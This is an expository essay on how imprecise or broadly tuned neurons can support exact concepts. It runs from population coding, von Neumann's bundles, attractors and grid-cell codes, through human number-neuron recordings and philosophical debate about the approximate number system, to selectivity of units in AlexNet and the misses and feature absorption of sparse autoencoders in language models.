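Neurons can be imprecise because they are noisy or because they respond to a wide range of things. Broad responses can make a population more precise, even though a single cell that responds broadly seems a poor guide to which of those things is present.

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of artificial neural networks, called this coarse coding. Suppose a circular track 10 metres long has ten detectors that switch on when a runner is within their range. If each one covers its own metre, they locate the runner to within a metre. If each covers 4.5 metres instead, and the ranges start a metre apart, then a range starts or ends every half metre. The runner therefore activates a different combination of detectors in each half-metre stretch, so the same ten detectors locate the runner to within half a metre.

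On a track, ranges of 1.5 metres would work just as well. On a field, where each detector covers a circle, larger circles have longer edges, so more edges pass through any small patch of ground. Widening the circles therefore lets the detectors together locate a single runner more precisely. With several runners, broad ranges make it harder to tell which combination of places is occupied, which is the superposition problem described earlier.

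Zhang and Sejnowski (1999), in *Neuronal Tuning*, worked out a general rule for noisy neurons with graded tuning curves. Making the curves wider has two effects:

- Each curve becomes less steep. The slope is inversely proportional to the width *w*, and Fisher information depends on the square of the slope, so each neuron's contribution is proportional to 1/*w*².
- More neurons respond to any one stimulus. If the stimulus varies in *D* dimensions, their number is proportional to *w* to the power *D*.

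Multiplying the two makes the total information proportional to *w* raised to the power *D* − 2. For a stimulus with one dimension, such as tilt, doubling the width halves the information. With two dimensions it makes no difference, with three it doubles the information, and with ten it would multiply the information by 256.

The rule assumes that the neurons' preferences are spread evenly over a range much wider than any tuning curve. Real stimuli have a limited range, and a neuron that responds almost equally to everything within it is useless. Brown and Bäcker (2006), in *Optimal neuronal tuning for finite stimulus spaces*, found that when the range is finite, narrow tuning is better for one or two dimensions, but there is a best width for three or more.

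Dogs differ from foxes and from one another in many ways, so moderately broad tuning probably helps a brain tell them apart. The sloping semantic tuning curves of concept cells are therefore not evidence that the population makes only coarse distinctions. But the rule concerns how well a population separates similar things, and a population can do this very well without marking a boundary between dogs and other animals.

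### How a graded signal becomes a yes or no

A brain can mark such a point with a threshold. A single neuron does this roughly, by firing only if its total input is high enough, but neurons sometimes fire when they shouldn't. In *Probabilistic Logics* (1956), the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine could give reliable answers if all its parts, including the one that produces the final output, sometimes fail.

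His solution was to send each signal along a bundle of many lines instead of one. If nearly all the lines are active, the signal means "yes", and if nearly none are, it means "no". Lines drop out or switch on by mistake, so the bundle needs regular cleaning up. Von Neumann used a component with three inputs that becomes active if at least two of them are. If a share *a* of the lines is active, and each component takes three lines at random, the share of active components is

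3*a*² − 2*a*³.

If 70% of the lines are active at first, the share rises to 78% after one step, then to 88%, 96% and more than 99%. If the share starts at 40%, it falls to 35%, 28%, 20% and 10%, and continues towards zero. So repeating the step turns a graded signal into a clear yes or no, with the dividing line at 50%.

Von Neumann also calculated how reliable such a system could be if each component failed once in 200 operations. A bundle of 1,000 lines would give an unclear or wrong result about 3% of the time. This would happen about 6 times in a million with 5,000 lines and about 3 times in 10 billion with 10,000 lines. He estimated that bundles of about 28,000 lines would let a human nervous system run for 10,000 years between serious errors. If the components in this design fail more than about 1.07% of the time, bundles of any size will have a substantial error rate. He assumed that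 components fail independently, and he shuffled the lines between steps to keep their errors from becoming correlated. Shared noise would make the bundles less reliable, as it did with the pools of neurons.

A network can also clean up a signal by feeding its activity back into itself until the activity stops changing. The patterns it can settle into are called attractors. John Hopfield described a well-known network of this kind in 1982. In a version with eight units, the pattern for "dog" might have units 1 to 4 on and the rest off, while the pattern for "cat" has units 1, 3, 5 and 7 on. The connections push two units towards the same state if they match each other in both patterns, and towards opposite states if they differ in both.

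Suppose a blurry picture of a dog turns on units 2, 3 and 4 but not unit 1. Unit 3 matches unit 1 in both patterns and is on, so it pushes unit 1 on. Units 6 and 8 differ from unit 1 in both patterns and are off, so they push it on too. The other units stay as they are, and the network settles into the complete "dog" pattern. Blurry pictures and clear ones now have exactly the same effect on later processing.

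Error-correcting codes go further by choosing patterns that are hard to confuse. The brain may have such a code for location. Grid cells, found in rats and other mammals, fire at regularly spaced places, so a group of cells with the same spacing shows where the animal is within an interval but not which interval it is in. Groups with different spacings can together identify the interval. Fiete, Burak and Brookings (2008), in *What Grid Cells Convey about Rat Location*, showed that the groups together can represent location over a range far larger than any of their spacings.

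Suppose four groups have spacings of 3, 5, 7 and 11 steps. Each group's reading is the remainder when we divide the rat's position by that group's spacing, so at position 8 the readings are 2, 3, 1 and 8. Together the four readings distinguish 3 × 5 × 7 × 11 = 1,155 positions, although the groups have only 26 possible readings in total. If the rat stays on a track with only 15 positions, numbered 0 to 14, the spare capacity can correct mistakes. When the third group wrongly reads 4 instead of 1, position 8 still matches three of the four readings, and every other position on the track matches at most two. A network that moves to the best match will recover position 8.

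Real grid cells fire at graded rates, and noise tends to shift every group's reading a little instead of making one badly wrong. The same principle still applies because most combinations of readings don't correspond to any place the animal could be. A fairly simple network can move a noisy combination to the nearest valid one. In codes of this kind, precision can improve exponentially with the number of neurons, while averaging independent neurons improves it only with the square root of their number.

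### A sharp boundary in the wrong place

None of these methods checks whether the boundary is correct. If a picture of a fox turns on units 1, 2 and 4 in the eight-unit network, the network settles into the same "dog" pattern as before, and later stages receive no sign that the picture was unusual. Error correction can fail in the same way. If the third group of grid cells reads 4 and the fourth reads 0 while the rat is at position 8, the best match is position 11, so the network outputs an exact location that is three steps from the rat.

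Averaging can even increase the number of errors. Suppose a dog cell averages 20 spikes for a Labrador and 16 for a wolf, and a later stage classifies anything above 14 as a dog. A single cell with the Poisson noise described earlier would misclassify the wolf about 63% of the time. If the later stage instead uses the average of 10,000 such cells with independent noise, it will misclassify the wolf practically every time. It will also always reject a sleeping Pekinese that averages 5 spikes. Averaging removes the noise and makes the boundary between "dog" and "not dog" sharp and repeatable, but it leaves wolves and some dogs on the wrong side.

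The cutoff between "yes" and "no" can also depend on how the system is built. When von Neumann made the same kind of clean-up stage from a different component, one that is active unless both of its inputs are, the cutoff moved from 50% to 61.8%. A bundle with 55% of its lines active would become "yes" in one machine and "no" in the other. Both answers are definite, and they differ because of the components rather than the meaning of the signal.

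Learning can make a category boundary more accurate. When an animal finds out that it has confused a wolf with a dog, its brain can give more weight to any cells that respond differently to the two. But this corrects only the kinds of mistake the animal discovers, so the boundary may still be wrong for animals it has never met.

A vague concept such as "tall" may have no correct boundary, so someone who thinks concepts are graded could fairly say that a graded signal represents it better than a network with a sharp cutoff does. For "odd", by contrast, researchers can check whether a sharp boundary is the right one.

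## Number as a test case: exact concepts and approximate neurons

A box either holds exactly eight eggs or it doesn't. Number-detecting neurons are less precise, since cells that respond most strongly to eight dots also respond to seven and nine. Vagueness in the concept can't explain this imprecision, because "eight", unlike "tall", has no borderline cases.

Number also has two practical advantages as a test. The closest numbers to eight are seven and nine, and a researcher can show a patient each of them many times in only a few minutes, but could never show everything that resembles a dog. The same number can appear as a group of dots or as a numeral, so researchers can check whether a cell responds to the number or to the way it looks.

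### Weber's law

People and many other animals can estimate how many things they see or hear without counting. Psychologists attribute this ability to the approximate number system. Its errors follow Weber's law, so how easily we can tell two numbers apart depends on their ratio, not their difference.

Suppose a person's estimates of a number *n* follow a bell curve centred on *n*, with a standard deviation of *n*/10. If we show this person 8 dots and 10 dots, they will pick the larger group about 94% of the time. For 10 and 12, which also differ by 2, the figure falls to 90%. For 80 and 100, which have the same ratio as 8 and 10, it is 94% again.

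The ability to distinguish numbers improves with age. According to *High-field fMRI at 7 Tesla reveals topographic responses tuned to number*, newborns can tell two numbers apart only if one is about three times the other, such as 4 and 12. Six-month-olds can manage a ratio of 1:2, six-year-olds 5:6, and adults up to 9:10.

In *The Number Sense Represents (Rational) Numbers* (2021), the philosophers Sam Clarke and Jacob Beck argue against critics who suspect that people in these experiments respond to something that usually varies with number, such as the total area of the dots. They point out that newborns can match the number of sounds they hear to the number of things they see, although sounds have no area. They also describe experiments in which joining dots into pairs with thin lines made people think there were fewer dots, even when they tried to ignore the lines. A small break in each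 line greatly reduced this effect, although it hardly changed the area or brightness of the picture.

Monkeys have neurons that might make such estimates in the intraparietal sulcus, a groove towards the top and back of the brain. According to Clarke and Beck, cells tuned to seven often fire for six or eight things and occasionally for five or nine, and the noise increases for larger numbers. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* describes another kind of response, which rises or falls steadily as the number grows. A cell that responds this way doesn't single out any number, but it could help other cells do so.

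### Dots and numerals in human neurons

Kutter, Bostroem and colleagues (2018) made the first recordings of such cells in people doing arithmetic, reported in *Single Neurons in the Human Brain Encode Numbers*. Nine patients did simple additions and subtractions while the researchers recorded from 585 neurons in the medial temporal lobe, which also contains concept cells. The first number in each calculation was between 1 and 5. The numbers appeared as dots in half of the trials and as numerals in the other half. The researchers varied the look of both so that they wouldn't mistake a cell that responded to dot size, for example, for a number cell.

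While the patients looked at the first number and kept it in mind, the firing of 92 neurons depended on the number of dots and that of 16 on the numeral. Only six neurons were tuned in both formats, when about three would be expected by chance, and four of the six preferred the same number in both. The dot neurons had graded tuning curves, so a neuron that preferred three dots fired less for two or four and less still for one or five. The numeral neurons fired much less for every numeral except their preferred one, and their firing declined only slightly further for more distant numbers.

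Kutter and colleagues suggest that this difference may explain why people judge amounts approximately but use number symbols exactly. However, numeral cells could be sharply tuned simply because the numerals 4 and 5 look much less alike than four dots and five dots do. A cell that recognised the shape of a 4 would have a sharp tuning curve even if it carried no information about quantity. The best sign that these cells represent numbers and not just shapes is that they respond slightly more to neighbouring numerals than to distant ones, a weak form of the graded tuning found in the dot cells.

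The researchers also trained a decoder to work out the number from the cells' activity. It was right 66% of the time for dots and 39% for numerals, compared with 20% for guessing. Its errors for dots were usually nearby numbers, while its errors for numerals were spread almost evenly. The decoder had far fewer numeral cells to work with, so its lower accuracy for numerals doesn't mean each cell was less informative. Still, the patients got over 90% of the sums right, so other neurons must have contributed to their exact use of numerals.

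Many of the dot cells also did not keep the same preference throughout a sum. Of the 92 cells tuned to the first number, 22 were also tuned to the second, and 9 of those preferred the same number both times, compared with the four or five expected by chance. A cell that prefers five dots only when they come first is a poor candidate for the brain's representation of "five", though some of the other cells may have narrowly missed the criterion for tuning.

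### The change at about four

In 2023, Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues tested larger numbers in *Distinct neuronal representation of small and large numbers*. Seventeen patients saw between zero and nine dots for half a second and then pressed a key to say whether the number was even or odd. This task needs an exact answer, because someone who mistakes eight dots for nine will press the wrong key.

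The patients made few mistakes with one to four dots, but from five upwards their mistakes increased with the number of dots. For the 14 patients whose results showed a clear turning point, it came at 3.7 on average. Psychologists call the fast, accurate judgment of small numbers subitizing. They have long disagreed about whether it depends on a separate system or on the approximate number system, whose errors with small numbers may be too small to notice.

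Of the 801 neurons recorded, 121 were tuned to the number of dots. The researchers had excluded cells that responded differently to odd and even numbers, or to different arrangements of the dots. Cells that preferred zero to three dots had similarly narrow tuning curves. From about four or five, the curves widened steadily as the preferred number increased, as Weber's law predicts. Only the cells for zero to three fired below their resting rate in response to other numbers.

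Comparing the cells' responses to different numbers puts the change between three and four, while a decoder and an analysis that grouped similar patterns of activity both put it between four and five. The recordings are therefore good evidence for a change near four, where the patients also began to make mistakes. They are weaker evidence for two separate systems, although the drop below the resting rate supports that idea, since less noise alone wouldn't cause it.

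Even the cells for small numbers had overlapping tuning curves, yet the patients made very few mistakes with those numbers. Nearly errorless judgments therefore don't seem to require exactly selective cells, which fits the mathematics of population codes.

### Zero as an amount and as a symbol

An empty picture contains nothing to count, so a cell that responds to it could represent the number zero or just the absence of anything to see. Kutter, Dehnen and colleagues (2024), in *Single-neuron representation of nonsymbolic and symbolic number zero*, tried to distinguish these possibilities using recordings from the same 17 patients, who had also judged the numerals 0 to 9.

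Of the 121 cells tuned to dots, 25 preferred the empty picture, about twice as many as expected if the numbers had equal shares. These cells fired more for one dot than for two. A cell that only signalled "nothing there" would not be expected to do this, so the result suggests that the cells represent zero as the smallest amount. Children show a similar pattern at about four, when they begin to confuse an empty set with one thing more often than with two. They usually understand zero as the smallest whole number at about six, long after they learn to count.

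The activity of the dot cells as a group still separated zero from one to four, as if zero were a category of its own. Numerals showed no such boundary, and Kutter and colleagues suggest that symbols allow zero to be represented alongside the other numbers. But the missing boundary is weak evidence for this, because only 15 cells were tuned to numerals, and the test would have picked out about 8 of the 801 neurons by chance.

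Five cells were tuned to both dots and numerals, and only two of these preferred the same number in both. Dots and numerals seem to activate mostly different cells in the medial temporal lobe, but this may not hold elsewhere. Kutter and colleagues mention a study of the brain's magnetic fields that found shared activity for empty sets and the numeral 0 towards the back of the brain. *Sensorimotor transformation of number in the primate parietal cortex* reports that when monkeys were preparing to produce a particular number, the firing of many parietal neurons depended on that number, whatever the format of the instruction. Graded tuning seems more general. According to *Population coding for visual and auditory quantity in human numerotopic maps*, recordings from patients show it in the parietal lobe too.

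### The argument from imprecision

Some researchers conclude from the approximate number system's errors that it doesn't represent number at all. When you glance at 23 things, the system doesn't reliably produce a representation of exactly 23. If it did, you would have no trouble telling 23 things from 22. These researchers reason that numbers are exact, with 23 exactly one more than 22, so the system must represent something else.

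Clarke and Beck discuss two versions of this argument. The psychologist Susan Carey wrote in 2009 that we don't experience the difference between eight and nine at all. She added that the system represents five and six as more alike than four and five, which hides that each whole number is exactly one more than the last. In 2017, the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argued that even a basic grasp of "eight" requires treating it as categorically different from seven, not just probably different. He calls the abilities of infants and animals "quantical" instead of numerical.

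Carey's first claim is too strong, because the ability to tell numbers apart declines smoothly without ever reaching zero. The person in the earlier example would pick the larger of eight and nine about 80% of the time. They would pick 1,000 over 999 about 50.3% of the time, although an experimenter would need roughly a quarter of a million trials to distinguish that from chance.

Clarke and Beck make a more general reply, which is that one can represent a precise thing imprecisely. A man has an exact weight, and someone who describes him as being as heavy as an American football player is still talking about his weight. They suspect that the argument persuades people because of a hidden assumption, which they call the sensitivity principle. It has two versions:

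- **Strong:** to represent a thing, you must be sensitive to all of its essential properties.
- **Weak:** to represent a thing, you must be sensitive to at least some of its essential properties.

The strong version would make the argument from imprecision work, since exactness is essential to numbers, but the strong version is false. Water is essentially H₂O, yet people thought about water for thousands of years before anyone knew that it contained hydrogen. The weak version doesn't help the argument, because a system could be insensitive to the exactness of numbers but sensitive to something else essential to them.

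Water may also be a counterexample to the weak version. If being H₂O is water's only essential property, people who knew no chemistry seem to have been sensitive to none. They could be called indirectly sensitive to it, since the clear, drinkable liquid they recognised was nearly always H₂O. But the approximate number system is sensitive to exact number in the same indirect sense, because its average estimate rises with every item added, so the argument from imprecision fails whether or not indirect sensitivity counts.

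Clarke and Beck think the system passes the weak test. Number, by its nature, depends on how we divide things up. A group entering a restaurant may be one party, four couples and eight people, but it has only one weight. The dumbbell experiments suggest that the approximate number system is sensitive to this, since joining two dots makes them count as closer to one thing.

Their reply defeats the argument as it stands, but the comparison with water has limits. People could think about water before chemistry because they drank it, washed in it and saw it fall from the sky. It is harder to say what connects a cell's firing to exactly eight things rather than to a range around eight. Clarke and Beck admit they have no theory of content that would explain this, and they say the leading theories based on function aren't fine-grained enough. An animal would rarely gain or lose much from the difference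 between eight berries and nine, so natural selection probably didn't give any cell the function of indicating exactly eight.

They may also have misread Carey. In *Numerical cognition needs more and better distinctions, not fewer*, the psychologists Hilary Barth and Anna Shusterman point out that Carey explicitly accepts that the system represents approximate number. She argued that it can't give anyone the concept of an exact whole number, and showing that the system represents numbers imprecisely doesn't refute that.

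### Exactly eight, or roughly eight

On Clarke and Beck's view, your approximate number system and your concept "eight" can both represent the same number in different ways, as an analogue watch and a digital one both show the time. A commentary printed just before Barth and Shusterman's objects that the two also differ in what they represent. If there are nine apples on a table, it is false that there are eight but true that there are roughly eight. As with the dog cell and foxes, a cell tuned to eight makes a mistake when it fires for nine if it represents "eight", but not if it represents "roughly eight".

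Clarke and Beck suggest that the system might represent a range, such as five to nine, or assign probabilities to different numbers. In a later reply to their critics, *Numbers, numerosities, and new directions*, they concede that this can't explain all of the imprecision. Someone who saw ten dots and represented "between 8 and 12" could reliably give the right answer by reporting the middle of the range, but people can't. So some of the error must come from noise in producing or using the representation.

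In *Contents of the approximate number system*, the philosopher Jack Lyons (2021) argues that the system represents whole numbers and the ratios between them, and that these contents are themselves approximate. Clarke and Beck reply that they don't know what "13ish" could mean if it isn't a range or a set of probabilities. One possible answer is that "13ish", unlike a range, has no exact ends. The same possibility came up with the glance at the speckled hen. If Lyons is right, the graded view describes well how we perceive number, but not the concept "thirteen".

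The philosopher Tyler Burge argued in 2010 that the system represents what he calls pure magnitudes, an idea that goes back to the ancient Greek mathematician Eudoxus. A pure magnitude is a quantity considered without specifying whether it is a length or a number. For example, a 6-metre rope stands in the same ratio to a 3-metre rope as six sheep do to three sheep. Burge's proposal suits a system that can compare and add amounts but shows no sign of counting, matching things one to one or moving from one number to the next.

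Clarke and Beck call this the leading alternative to their own view and raise two objections. First, Eudoxus's theory was designed to cover ratios such as that between the diagonal and the side of a square, which is √2, and there is no evidence that the system can represent such ratios. Second, a quantity that could equally be a length doesn't depend on how we divide things up, so it can't explain the dumbbell effect. Burge and two colleagues answer that the system represents a particular kind of magnitude, the size of a group's membership, which does depend on how we divide things up. Clarke and Beck reply that this is simply whole number under another name. The two sides are now close, since both accept that the system tracks how many things there are, and neither thinks that it represents the step from each whole number to the next.

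### Whether the system represents fractions

Clarke and Beck also claim that the system represents fractions, because infants, apes and monkeys can respond to the proportion of one kind of thing in a mixture. But an animal might do this by comparing areas of colour, without using number.

In *Rational number representation by the approximate number system*, Qu, Clarke and colleagues (2024) tested this by showing adults two boxes of red and blue dots for 1.5 seconds. Participants had to choose the box that gave the better chance of drawing a favoured colour at random. Some dots were joined in pairs, which makes them seem fewer without changing the area of each colour.

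The participants chose correctly 78.3% of the time when no dots were joined. Accuracy rose to 81.9% when the joined dots should have made the better box look even better by comparison, and fell to 70.6% when they should have made it look worse. People therefore seem to base these judgments at least partly on the number of things, not just on area.

In a second experiment, new participants repeated a line from "Mary had a little lamb" out loud while they chose, which makes it hard to count or reason in words. Their overall accuracy was 75.3%, compared with 76.6% in the first experiment, a difference that was not statistically significant. The groups had only 24 and 26 people, so a small effect could have been missed, but most of the ability clearly remained.

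These results don't show that the system represents a fraction as a single number. The philosopher Christopher Peacocke objects that one can recognise that 6:4 and 3:2 are the same ratio without thinking of that ratio as a number. Brian Ball argues that fractions, unlike ratios, can be added. A quarter plus a quarter is a half, but if one box has one blue ball for every three red and another has two blue for every three red, the ratio after mixing them depends on how many balls each box held. Qu and colleagues found in a later analysis that their participants' choices fitted part-whole proportions, such as "a quarter of the dots are blue", better than ratios, such as "one blue for every three red". This favours fractions, but they didn't test whether people can add them. Even if people can, the system would be no more exact, since it would represent 3.5 as imprecisely as 8.

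### How counting produces exact numbers

To count a group of things, you say the number words in a fixed order, give exactly one word to each thing, and take the last word as the answer. Two ideas make this exact. In one-to-one correspondence, each thing has exactly one partner, with none left over. Under the successor rule, every whole number is followed by another that is greater by exactly one. You can reach any whole number by starting from zero and repeatedly adding one.

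Counting is much more accurate than estimating. If the person in the earlier example glances at 8 dots and rounds their estimate to the nearest whole number, they will be exactly right about 47% of the time. For 100 dots, this falls to about 4%. If they instead count the 100 dots and make a slip on one dot in every thousand, they will be right about 90% of the time, and they can count again to check.

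Averaging many glances would also help, but the number of glances needed grows roughly with the square of the number of things. To tell 8 from 9 with an error rate of 1%, the person would need to average about 16 independent estimates, and to tell 80 from 81 they would need about 1,400. The number of steps in counting grows only in proportion to the number of things.

A brain can count to eight without a neuron that responds only to groups of eight. It has to tell the word "eight" from "seven", which sounds quite different, and keep track of which things it has already counted. Nobody can see the difference between 447 dots and 448, but the written numerals have different last digits. A brain that can recognise ten digits and their positions can identify any number short enough to read, so imprecise cells only have to make easy distinctions between symbols instead of hard ones between amounts.

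One-to-one correspondence can be exact even without number words. A shepherd who drops a pebble in a bag for each sheep that leaves in the morning can find out in the evening whether any are missing, without knowing how many there are. The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez suggests that the approximate number system might only compare groups, by a noisy form of this matching. Clarke and Beck reply that preschool children can compare the dots they see with a group that has just been covered, in displays of up to 58 dots. Visual memory holds only three or four separate objects, so the children can't be matching the dots one by one and must remember something about how many there were.

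### People without words for exact numbers

If number words are the source of exactness, people whose language lacks them should be able to estimate but not to reason about exact numbers. As evidence for this, Clarke and Beck cite research by Peter Gordon with the Pirahã and by Pierre Pica and colleagues with the Mundurukú, two peoples of the Brazilian Amazon. The Mundurukú, who have no words for numbers above about five, could compare and add large groups of dots approximately but did badly at exact subtraction with numbers above four or five.

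A later study of the Pirahã by Michael Frank and colleagues complicates this. They found that the language has no word for any exact number, not even for "one". Pirahã speakers could still match a row of objects in front of them with the same number of objects, even for fairly large numbers, but they made mistakes when they had to do it from memory. So people without number words can apparently understand that two groups must match exactly, but they have trouble remembering an exact number or carrying it from one place to another. Number words may be a tool for doing this.

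This evidence supports the claim that number words greatly extend what people can do with exact numbers. It gives weaker support to the claim that people without such words have no exact number concepts. These communities differ from the usual research subjects in other ways, such as schooling and how often people need an exact total.

### Whether approximate neurons ground exact concepts

Kutter and colleagues think that number symbols get their meaning by becoming linked to the older neurons for amounts. Their main evidence is that numeral cells respond slightly to neighbouring numerals, which they take to be inherited from the approximate system. But numerals that are close in value are also close together in the counting sequence, so learning the order of the number words might produce the same effect. The small overlap between dot cells and numeral cells is also hard to reconcile with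 a direct link between them, at least in the medial temporal lobe.

Evidence from children supports the same conclusion. Barth and Shusterman report that children don't learn the meanings of number words by attaching them to approximate amounts. This makes sense because seven or nine things often give the same impression as eight, so a child who attached "eight" to that impression would need something else to learn that the word excludes seven and nine.

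Carey proposes that children first learn the list of number words as a meaningless sequence. They learn what "one", "two" and "three" mean using the system that tracks a few objects at a time. They then notice that each next word in the list goes with one more thing, and apply this to the rest of the list. The change in tuning at about four fits this account quite well, since the cells are sharpest for the numbers whose words children learn first. But the patients were adults who had used numbers for decades, so we can't tell from their neurons how the concepts developed.

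The approximate number system probably still supports exact arithmetic. It lets you see that 48 + 39 isn't 807 before you have worked out the answer. Commentators on Clarke and Beck's paper also note that people with a more accurate approximate number system tend to do better at mathematics in school, although this might be because practice with mathematics sharpens the system. However, Clarke and Beck mention adults with damage to the front of the brain who can still estimate but no longer have precise number concepts.

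Approximate neurons most plausibly support exact number concepts without being the source of their exactness. The exactness comes from matching things one to one and from the rule for moving to the next number, both of which a brain can carry out with imprecise cells. But the rule has to cover numbers that nobody will ever reach, and a person's actual counting also fits a rule that changes somewhere beyond the numbers they have reached, just as a person's past additions can fit both plus and quus.

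## What units and features in artificial networks detect and miss

A thorough test of one concept cell would take about 75 hours of a patient's time. A computer can run the same 30,000 pictures through an artificial network in minutes and record every unit. In most networks the same picture always produces the same response, so one showing is enough instead of six. A large collection of pictures will therefore expose most of a unit's misses and false alarms, although it won't include every possible picture of a dog. Researchers can also switch a unit off, or turn it up, and see how the network's answers change.

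### A butterfly unit in AlexNet

Gale and colleagues ran this kind of test on AlexNet, a network from 2012 that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. They used the 721,536 photographs that AlexNet classified correctly and examined 5,210 units in its last three hidden layers.

One unit in AlexNet met an earlier standard for an object detector, but it did not respond at all to 72 of the 1,241 photographs of Monarch butterflies in the collection. Bolei Zhou and colleagues had called a unit an object detector if more than 75% of the 60 photographs that activated it most showed the same object. For this unit, 59 of the 60, or 98%, showed a Monarch butterfly. Its responses to the other Monarch butterflies were spread over its whole range. The collection included only photographs that AlexNet classified correctly, so other units must have carried the information needed to recognise the 72.

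A lower threshold detects more Monarch butterflies but also includes far more photographs of other things. More than 120,000 photographs activated the unit to some degree, and only about 1% of them showed a Monarch.

Another unit that preferred Monarchs had the highest informedness (hit rate minus false alarm rate) in the sample, 0.91, but nearly all the photographs above its best threshold showed something else. Gale and colleagues call the share of activations that were wrong a false alarm rate. The usual false alarm rate is the share of other photographs that activate the unit, and it can't have been above 9%. So many activations were wrong because there were about 720,000 other photographs. On the score for exact selectivity, where 1 is perfect, the best unit reached only 0.08.

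Other measures had made such units look much better. One takes the average response to a category, subtracts the average response to everything else, and divides by the sum of the two. The first butterfly unit scored 0.92 on this measure. It averaged about 39 for Monarchs, so its average for everything else must have been about 1.6. That average is low because more than 80% of the photographs produced no response, even though many thousands did. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding Trained CNNs by Indexing Neuron Selectivity*, proposed an index that counts how many categories appear among the up to 100 images that activate a unit most. It picked out units for ladybirds and digital clocks, but it can't reveal misses because it ignores every ladybird outside the top 100.

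Researchers also generate artificial pictures that activate a unit as strongly as possible, then look at what the pictures resemble. When Gale and colleagues showed such pictures to volunteers, most volunteers saw an object in the pictures for fewer than 5% of the hidden units tested. Even a clear picture could be misleading about which category a unit responded to most. Volunteers saw dogs in the pictures for one unit, and the photograph that activated it most was of a retriever, but its average response was highest for the category "monitor".

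The butterfly unit probably responds to some visual property that is more common in Monarchs than in other things. It may help the network recognise butterflies without being a butterfly detector. Gale and colleagues mention a study in which removing the most selective units harmed recognition of their preferred categories more than recognition of other categories.

The units that Zhou's group had rated best for buses in two newer networks were no more selective than those in AlexNet. Bowers and colleagues found units that were exactly selective for letters and words, but in much smaller networks. Gale and colleagues accept that the difference might be due to network size, and not only to the need to hold several things in memory at once.

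### Features learned by a second network

Since single units are poor detectors, many researchers now look for better ones in combinations of units. Their main tool is the sparse autoencoder. A language model turns each token, which is a word or part of a word, into a long list of numbers at every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, a small model from Google, the list has 2,304 numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rewrite such a list *x* as a sum:

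*x* ≈ *z*₁*d*₁ + *z*₂*d*₂ + … + *z*ₘ*d*ₘ.

Each *d* is a fixed direction that the autoencoder has learned, and each *z* is the strength of that direction for the current token. The strengths can't be negative, and almost all of them are zero. A common way to achieve this is to train the autoencoder to minimise

(reconstruction error)² + *λ* × (*z*₁ + *z*₂ + … + *z*ₘ),

where *λ* sets how heavily activity counts against it. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength on each token, a feature. An autoencoder may learn a million features for a layer with a few thousand numbers, because the directions can overlap as long as few of them are active at once.

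To name a feature, researchers collect the passages that activate it most, and a person or another language model writes a label that fits them, such as "harmful request". Like the top 60 photographs, these passages show what activates the feature but not what it misses.

AlexNet's butterfly unit is part of AlexNet itself, but a feature is part of an autoencoder's description of another network. If a "dog" feature does not activate on a sentence about a dog, the language model may have failed to detect the dog, or the autoencoder may have described the model badly.

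### Features that stay silent on matching text

Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured how often features miss. They avoided labels, because a wrong label would make a good feature look unreliable. For each feature, they took three steps:

1. Collect 15 passages that activate the feature.
2. Give them to a language model, which writes ten new passages of the same kind.
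3. Count how many of the new passages activate the feature.

The share that does so is the feature's sensitivity, which is its hit rate for text that resembles what already activates it.

The method depends on the new passages being similar to the originals, so the researchers had people rate the similarity without knowing where each passage came from. The raters judged 79% of the new passages that had failed to activate a feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it. The misses were therefore mostly not caused by the language model writing dissimilar passages.

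In an autoencoder with a million features, 1,347 of those tested were highly interpretable, meaning that another language model could predict from their labels when they would fire. Most of these fired on more than half of the ten new passages used to test each one, but 82 fired on half or fewer, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. Ten passages is a small sample, but if every feature had a true hit rate of 90%, only about two of the 1,347 would score 50% or less by chance. Eight features fired on none of the ten. The test may have been unfair to three of them, because the new passages began with the words that should have activated the feature, leaving no context before them.

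Larger autoencoders did worse on average. Those with about 65,000 features had average hit rates of 92% to 94%, compared with 85% to 87% for those with a million.

These figures leave out most features. The researchers sampled 10,000 from the million-feature autoencoder and kept 2,061. They dropped features that fired too rarely to provide 15 passages, and those that often stopped firing when a passage was cut to about 20 tokens. In the comparison of autoencoder sizes, this filtering removed 51% of features from the smaller ones and 79% from the largest. The results therefore describe fairly common features that don't need much context, and nobody knows how reliable the others are.

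High sensitivity also doesn't show that a feature covers everything its label suggests. Suppose a feature labelled "harmful request" fires only on requests about weapons. The 15 passages and the ten new ones will all be about weapons, so the feature could score 100% and still miss every request for help with fraud. Tian and colleagues kept the test this narrow because they wanted to judge the feature and not its label, but someone who relies on the label needs a broader test.

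### When "algebra" absorbs "math"

One cause of misses is the penalty used to train sparse autoencoders. All algebra is mathematics, so a language model may represent a passage about algebra by combining a "math" direction with an "algebra" direction. The penalty is lower if the autoencoder uses one feature for this passage instead of two, even though both apply.

To see why, suppose the two directions are at right angles and each has length 1. Two separate features must each have a strength of 1, so the penalty is 2*λ*. A single feature pointing halfway between them reproduces the passage equally well with a strength of √2, so the penalty is only about 1.41*λ*. Training therefore favours an "algebra" feature that also contains the "math" direction. The "math" feature then stays off for algebra, although it still fires for branches of mathematics that have no feature of their own. Chanin,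 Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption*.

They first produced it in artificial data made from four known directions. When the directions occurred independently, the autoencoder recovered all four. But when one direction could occur only together with another, the feature for the more general direction stopped firing whenever the more specific direction was present.

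They then looked for absorption in Gemma 2 2B, using the first letters of words because it is easy to check whether a word starts with S. One feature fired on most words starting with S, but not on "short". A separate feature fired on "short". Its direction pointed towards "starts with S" only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it contributed a similar amount to "starts with S".

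To find out which feature the model relied on, the researchers removed features one at a time while the model named the first letter of "short". Removing the "short" feature reduced the model's preference for S far more than removing any other. When they took the "starts with S" part out of the "short" feature and repeated the test, removing the feature made little difference. So the model did represent that "short" starts with S, and the miss came from the autoencoder, which had put that information in the "short" feature.

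Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. It was more common in larger autoencoders and in those that allowed fewer features to be active at once. Tian and colleagues found lower sensitivity in the same two kinds of autoencoder, so absorption may explain some of their results. But their test probably misses a lot of absorption, because if a "math" feature never fires on algebra, its 15 passages contain no algebra, and the new passages may not either.

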